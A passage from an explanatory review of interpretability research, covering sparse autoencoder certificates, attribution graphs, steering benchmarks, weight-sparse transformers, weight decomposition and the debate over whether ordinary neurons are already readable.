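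The last column belongs to their proposal for certifying that a reconstruction preserves enough of a model's behaviour. They prove an upper limit on the original model's loss, calculated by way of the SAE:

original loss ≤ loss with the SAE + average gap + Bη + sampling margin

The gap is the average difference in loss with and without the reconstruction. η is the share of new passages that need latents absent from an earlier sample, and B, about 17 bits here, is the most that such a passage can add. Every prediction is first mixed half and half with a uniform guess to keep the loss bounded. With unlimited test data, the sampling margin vanishes, which leaves 6.21 + 0.92 + 17 × 0.0029, or about 7.17 bits, for layer 30.

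A reconstruction gets a certificate if the limit is below the 16.97 bits of uniform guessing. Layers 4 to 16 can't meet this threshold however much data there is, but layers 20 to 30 can. The threshold is lenient, since layer 20 meets it even though the model with that layer's reconstruction agrees with the original's top choice only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also say that a certificate covers only overall predictive behaviour, not whether any latent means what its label suggests or has a causal role. A certificate can therefore rule out some very bad reconstructions, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the features.

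### Attribution graphs

Tests of single latents don't show how the latents combine. Attribution graphs are meant to show this, for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) builds these graphs on a replacement model, which substitutes a cross-layer transcoder for the original model's MLPs. The paper applies the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

The nodes in a graph are the input tokens, the active latents, the candidate next tokens and error nodes, which stand for what the transcoder fails to rebuild. According to its PyPI page, the software package *circuit-tracer* makes these graphs by calculating the direct effect of each token, active latent and error node on every other latent and on the output. With the attention patterns held fixed, these direct effects add up. For example, if a latent for France has a strength of 3 and its connection to a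 latent for Paris has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the Paris latent. If the Paris latent's total input is 2, the France latent accounts for three quarters of it, and the remaining 0.5 comes from other latents, tokens or error nodes.

How much of a model's behaviour the graphs explain depends first on how well the replacement model reproduces it. The largest replacement model chooses the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the paper. Error nodes let a graph include what the transcoder missed, but an arrow from an error node shows only that something unidentified had an effect. Sparse feature circuits, another way to trace links between latents, also keep the error separate. Anthropic says in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output.

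Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph can show that information about France moved from an early word to the last one, but not why the model attended to that early word. For some tasks, choosing where to attend may be most of the computation. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention patterns through interactions between features, and added the results to the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents.

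A graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes a surrogate. To test it, users of the circuit-tracer package can set latents to chosen values and see how the model's output changes. If weakening the France latent makes "Paris" less likely, as the graph predicts, that supports the graph. Like the other causal tests, this check can give misleading results because of backups and dormant routes.

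### Steering compared with simpler methods

If latents give good control over what a model does, steering with them should compare well with other ways of changing its output. *AxBench* tests this by giving a model ordinary instructions and using each method to bring a given concept, such as baseball, into the answer. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one that ignores the concept gets 0.

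In *AxBench* (2025), prompting a model to include a concept worked much better than SAE steering, and also better than LoRA, a light form of additional training. This gives developers good reason to prefer prompting, but it is weak evidence about whether models use their latents, because these models were trained to follow instructions and prompting benefits from all of that training.

A poor score can also mean that the researchers steered with the wrong latent. *AxBench* relied on descriptions written by a language model. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled latents in Gemma 2 by finding those whose activity matched the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They then removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag. They also chose a separate steering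 strength for each latent, whereas *AxBench* had used the same strength for all.

With these changes, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, though it still did worse than prompting. This suggests that bad labels and settings caused much of the original failure. But the new method needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary, and it was tested only on concepts for which a promising latent had already been found. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may not find a suitable latent.

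Prompting doesn't always work better than editing a model's activations. In CLaS-Bench, a 2026 comparison by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the task was to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in one of 32 languages. Scores ran from 0 to 100 and reflected both whether the answer was in the right language and whether it was relevant. An English instruction scored 67.7. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages, without an SAE, scored 84.5. The same approach applied to SAE latents scored only 42.3. The SAE's reconstruction error can't explain this gap, because the researchers added the error back after each edit. The choice of layer might explain some of it, since SAEs were available for only five layers and the two methods used different layers.

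## Can a network be trained with so few connections that it can be read directly?

A sparse autoencoder always leaves part of a model's activations unexplained, and the model may depend on that part. A network with few enough connections for a person to follow wouldn't need a separate description. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train small language models like this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, keeping as few as one weight in 1,000.

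A network with few active units can still be hard to read, because ten active neurons can each connect to thousands of others. In a dense network, some of those connections may exist only because features share directions. The essay *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls these interference weights. It recommends weight sparsity as a simple way to be sure they are absent, though at a "terrible cost" in training.

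### Training with few weights

OpenAI's models are nearly standard transformers trained on Python code that GPT-4 models wrote, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become non-zero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network, and the share of non-zero weights usually shrinks over the first half of the run.

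This method fixes the number of non-zero weights, so researchers can widen a network without adding connections. Wider models with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Making a network sparser without changing its size also shrank its circuits, but worsened its predictions.

These models keep one dense part, a table of about 4.2 million numbers that records how likely each of the 2,048 tokens is to follow any other. The table's meaning is obvious, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

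### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a sparse network is too big to read whole, so Gao and colleagues looked for the part that performs a given task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string, because that determines which operation follows.

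A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The residual stream is the list of numbers that the network keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

To find a small circuit, Gao and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained an on-off switch for every node. The training minimised the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on. Switching a node off fixed its activation at its average over ordinary training text. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which a model reaches if it always gives the correct answer a probability of 86%.

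At equal task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicts code equally well. They are sufficient for the task because the model still does it when everything outside them is held at its average. To test necessity, Gao and colleagues held only the circuit's few nodes at their averages, and performance on the task collapsed.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head computes a key and a value for each earlier token, and a query for the current token. It then takes a weighted average of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query.

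One neuron in the first layer is positive for any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the second neuron's sign to the end of the string. A positive value there makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

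Gao and colleagues checked that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all kinds of training text. This harmed the network less than a fifth as much as removing the head's output did. They also counted 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Some of the nodes have one meaning across all training text, but others don't, so a name that fits a node on this task may not fit it elsewhere.

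### Counting brackets

A flat list in Python ends with one closing bracket, and a list inside a list ends with two. The circuit that chooses between them works in three steps:

1. Each opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, and an attention head adds these up into an "open bracket" signal.
2. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token. Its output is therefore the average of the signal over the whole context, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
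3. A second head uses this average as its query. It has an attention sink, which absorbs its attention when no token attracts enough. If the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If it is high, the head produces a signal for two closing brackets.

The weakness is in the second step, because an average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose that the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented):

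| Context | Tokens | Opening brackets | Average | Brackets the circuit closes | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Nested list with a long row | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake, and the model made both. An unmatched bracket in a code comment caused it to close a flat list with two brackets. The unpruned model closed long nested lists with only one bracket, and these failures varied with the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

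This is good evidence that the circuit describes the model, because the researchers used the wiring to predict specific wrong answers on inputs unlike those in the task. The result for dense models shows that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training. It is less conclusive about mechanism, because a dense network could make the same mistake for a different reason.

Gao and colleagues also did some of the simplifying by hand. They removed a layer that repeated what the first head did and a final layer that amplified the answer, and they rescaled two channels to compensate. Their diagram has seven nodes and four edges, but the channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Another 59 components that their account leaves out have 1,217 more. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

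The team interpreted one more circuit by hand. It tracks the type of a variable called "current". One head copies the variable's name onto the token that defines it as a set or a string. When the name appears again, a second head finds the token with the matching name and copies the type from there. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

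### Does pruning find the model's own circuit?

A search over thousands of switches might assemble a circuit that the intact model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) tested for this in two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, mostly held up. On two tasks the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one, and on a third, two of the three sparse models did.

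Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task. After "when leo went to the woods," the correct next word was "is", and after the same phrase with "rita" it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needs about 10 nodes. The real behaviour was therefore easier to find, but pruning could also produce a behaviour that the model has no reason to have.

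Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. If the two people always differ in gender, a model can also get the pronoun right by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The intact model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on this shortcut. Drori pruned it 100 times with different random seeds, using only sentences with one male and one female name. Of the 77 circuits that performed well on those sentences, many used the shortcut and got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

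Drori blames the pruning and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. The circuits may also be less faithful than OpenAI's, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages (mean ablation). Using averages would have given circuits of about 100 nodes even for the task of choosing between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one called causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts and requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable.

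This criticism applies less to the bracket circuit than to the others, because the researchers tested its predictions on the whole model. Drori's shortcut circuits would have failed such a test, because they predict the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender, while the intact model usually predicts the right one.

### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight, record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. For example, removing one weight in OpenAI's model mainly changes its predictions at the Python keywords "import" and "from".

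To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L₀ is the intact model's loss, L₁ is the loss without the weight, and L₂ is the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule accounts for the weight's whole effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does *not* apply should recover almost nothing. A weight passes if restoring it where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half of the text. The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose score was reliably high across ten new samples of text.

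| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The gap between sparse and dense models is large and widens under the stricter test. Still, about 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zeros, which are about 98 to 99% of the weights.

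The figures may underestimate what a person could find, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and not to meanings such as "this is a person". Changing the language model that writes the rules can also shift the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the four models keep the same order. A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers and has nine non-zero input weights, several of which handle numbers of different lengths. All the test text resembled the training text, so we don't know whether the rules hold on unfamiliar inputs.

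### The price

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Modern chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights break up those blocks. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Better software would help, but they argue that even special hardware could not fully close the gap, because it would have to route every weight separately.

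The circuits also become less clean as tasks get harder, with concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though less so than in dense models. Some nodes carry information in how strongly they are active, so a complete explanation has to account for more than when they are on.

Gao and colleagues could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists doing so as an open challenge. When OpenAI announced the method, Gao and colleagues wrote that it was unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly. They hope instead to build a series of readable models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, in case the same circuit patterns recur in larger models.

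Limiting active neurons is a less drastic restriction. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. Given descriptions of its neurons, a language model was 87% accurate at judging whether a neuron was active, compared with 61% for a dense model of equal loss and 50% for guessing. In 14 of 15 examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12. But each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, while OpenAI's circuits cover every prompt in a task. The neurons' weights are also still dense, so a reader can name the active neurons more easily than trace their connections.

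### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to read an existing dense model. They train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models, in both directions, before every attention and MLP layer. Besides predicting text, the sparse model has to work in hybrids, where a computation starts in either model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. The hybrid's output should match the dense model's.

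They tested this twice, with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they found a channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They then used the bridge to translate this change and added the result to the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The second test used lines of code that should end in a colon, such as "while True". Changing one channel made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

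Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand. A successful edit also doesn't show that the dense model follows the same steps as the sparse one, since an intervention can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They suggest a version that needs less compute because it covers only a narrow, important kind of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

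### Splitting dense weights into simple parts

Another approach takes the dense model's own weights apart. A weight matrix W can be broken up as

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

where each part reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. There are endless ways to choose the parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parts of which few matter on any one token. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an adversarial search picks to do the most damage. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 mattering per token. With only the parts that matter, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8 to 12% of its training.

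Whether their circuits reproduce the model's behavior depends heavily on the test. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Ordinary pruning finds a circuit of 14 parts that produces this answer, but it fails completely when the adversary may restore any of the removed parts. A circuit found under the adversarial test needs 158 parts. For "The princess lost", ordinary pruning finds six parts that give "her" a probability of 0.895, above the full model's 0.586. Under the adversarial test, that probability falls below 0.0005.

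Discarding a part can thus help a circuit by removing something that worked against the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this affects much of the research on circuits. It is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's 12 nodes are all that matters for closing a string, although the comparison with dense models may still hold, because both kinds of model were pruned in the same way. The adversarial standard has limits too. A 20-step search moderately damages the decomposed model, and a 160-step search ruins it.

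The method has worked poorly in larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split one matrix in each of three models, the largest with eight billion parameters. They tie each part to a feature in the activations and train the parts to reproduce that matrix's output rather than the whole model's. To test the parts from Gemma 2 2B, a language model was shown four texts that activate one part and one text that activates another. It picked out the odd one 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the same as guessing, for parts found with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues' parts are therefore easier to read, but they were trained without the safeguard against adversarial removal, which was left out because its effects were mixed or negative.

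In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the 48 dense attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 with the product of two sparse ones, then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained sparsely from the start with the same number of non-zero weights, and it needed less than 1% as much text. Removing the circuits they found in it harmed performance on all four test tasks, while removing those found in the sparsely trained model had little effect on two of them.

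This way of getting sparse weights takes much less compute, but the result is far less sparse than OpenAI's. The sparse GPT-2 has nearly a third as many weights as the original, so each unit has many more connections to follow. Yan and colleagues also warn against assuming that every unit is independent or has a single meaning. Their largest model was Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one of its matrices and left the rest of the model dense.

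## Are ordinary neurons already sparse and readable?

Sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse training are both responses to the belief that nobody can read an ordinary network neuron by neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this belief rests largely on misread evidence, including some that Cammarata helped produce at OpenAI. The essay also claims that a neuron's odd responses are mostly extensions of a single job, and that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

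Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis. The research comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Goodfire's commercial interest makes checks by outsiders more valuable, though it isn't evidence against the findings.

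### The cat-and-car neuron

A well-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that it detects whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Such neurons worried them because connections between polysemantic neurons are unreadable too. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

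Their evidence came from feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Cammarata now blames this tool for the confusion. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, explains that InceptionV1's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that the search for the highest activation adds whiskers and fur to the image, whether or not the neuron depends on them. Cammarata's team kept the search close to the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppresses the neuron most.

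On the new reading, 4e:55 detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames, pointed car fronts and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. This is better evidence than a list of top examples, because the flames and jets have no whiskers or headlights. It is less obvious how a V shape explains the cat legs on the 2020 list. Flat-fronted vans would be a good further test, since they should activate a car-front detector but not a V-shape detector.

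Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, tracing and ablation suggested that the "dog" neurons detect anything symmetrical that faces the camera, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature across other neurons and reads it back. This reinterpretation removes a well-known piece of evidence for superposition in real networks, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which do learn superposition.

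### One job with offshoots

Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for what researchers mistook for arbitrary packing. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy".

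This explanation is easy to overuse. 雷峰网 illustrates it with a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A chain like that could connect almost any two objects, so a plausible path constructed afterwards proves little. Watching the neuron develop is much better evidence, and Cammarata has done this for some neurons. But even when the path is real, if a neuron responds to both rapeseed and broccoli, a reader can't tell from its activity alone which of them is in the picture.

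The essay's strongest results are for image models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. So a network can be readable without anyone forcing it to be sparse, though the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it.

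In another experiment, described by 雷峰网, Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the ten neurons covered a broader category. One, for example, replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, these ten should each have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

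The test is fairly strict because signals cannot bypass this layer. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues used superposition mainly for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. Compressing a layer that handles rare objects would be a harder test.

### What the 90% counts

In Qwen3 and most other recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input. It passes one of them, the gate, through a function that stays close to zero when the sum is negative, then multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector w by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Positive and negative activations therefore push the residual stream in opposite directions, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate poles.

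Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

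The figure is higher when counting poles than it would be when counting neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and even those could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on whether weak activations are included. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its responses seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat", which the neuron was helping to predict. The labelling tool had missed this because it used only earlier words. For strong activations alone, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of poles aren't arbitrary mixtures. Bricken and colleagues rated examples from the full activation range, and their median neuron scored zero. The two results come from very different models and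 also apply different standards.

### How many neurons does a prediction need?

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more exact measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

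With a hypothetical loss of 2 nats per token, a 2.9% increase adds 0.058 nats. This multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by e^−0.058, a reduction of about 6%. That is modest given how much was discarded, but it is an average, and the damage could be serious for a few kinds of text. The result shows only that the model can mostly do without the weak activations, and doesn't establish whether a person can read the strong ones.

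inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

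| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons in an explanation matters more to a reader than their share of the model. A list of 286,000 neurons does not explain one token, even if every neuron has a clear name. But explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

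The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together gives the same loss with 12%.

Routing tokens to experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code because they rarely receive anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, instead of with the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from grouping the tokens. This may not apply to Goodfire's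 model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

This is an easy test. Suppose a neuron responds to Colorado. Random passages rarely mention any American state, so the description "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Including passages about Utah would show which description is better. A judge that is accurate on an even mix of passages can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. If a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest, the judge will flag more than 50 wrong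 passages for every right one.

Simulation is harder, because the judge has to estimate how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with simulated ones and found that this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. For example, if removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair would undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% means that the simulation undid about 0.0058. Unlike the detection test, this one ties the description to what the model computes. However, the result covers only strong activations. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that descriptions are also most precise there.

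The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions identify some of what activates the neurons, though perhaps not all of it. Feature visualisation passed a similar test in 2020, when it produced images that strongly activated neuron 4e:55, but Cammarata now thinks those images were misleading.

The companion paper's claims are more cautious than the essay's title. Most neurons have either a single "mode", meaning a group of contexts in which they do the same thing, or one mode that matters far more than the rest. Some have several modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One example is a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

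### Reading what a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic provide independent support for interpreting neurons. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. The automated description of those inputs doesn't mention the name.

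In one study's sample, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though a neuron could still serve different purposes at different times. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. Factual knowledge therefore seems to be readable but not sparse.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped auditors find hidden behaviours.

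### Superposition somewhere else

A network with readable neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 1.3 million neurons write to a stream of only a few thousand numbers.

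Linsefors gives three more reasons to doubt that superposition is everywhere. It would cause too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worth it. Also, when Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weights into simple parts, they found fewer active MLP parts than neurons. We would expect more parts than neurons if the neurons held extra features. This last result comes from a four-layer model, so it may not hold for large ones.

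If Linsefors is right, naming the neurons is the easier part of the work. Neurons in different layers interact through the crowded residual stream, which can produce interference weights between unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expect that even with a perfect list of features, some interference weights would remain, including large ones between features that never occur together. They also hold the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context.

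Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron showed that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds other cases, such as perpendicular features that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a network stores two features in two neurons, along the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than dimensions, so this isn't superposition. Cammarata could be right that superposition was the wrong explanation for a neuron's behaviour even if the neuron is polysemantic.

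### What would settle the dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three sceptical reactions to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and said that the post misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the work is interesting but doesn't significantly change the big picture.

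All three responded before the companion paper appeared. Its measurements answer part of Potts's complaint but do less to answer Hilton's, because someone could name 90% of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what hundreds of thousands of them compute together. Cammarata acknowledges that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter, and that the findings are not a full solution.

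The 90% figure is easier to check, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it. In a convincing study, raters would judge neurons, SAE latents and artificial mixtures of two neurons without knowing which is which, using examples from the whole activation range. If raters also find "one main job" in many of the mixtures, the standard is too loose. Detection tests should use near misses such as the Utah passages instead of random text.

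The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes testing the descriptions on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The suggested standard is that a description should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

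Weak activations need a separate test, which could start by checking which predictions account for the 2.9% rise in loss. If removing weak activations makes every prediction slightly worse, they are probably close to noise, and descriptions can safely ignore them. If it mainly worsens predictions that depend on rare facts or particular skills, the neurons have secondary functions that a description of their strongest activations would miss.

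## Do models and detectors built on few features hold up when the inputs change?

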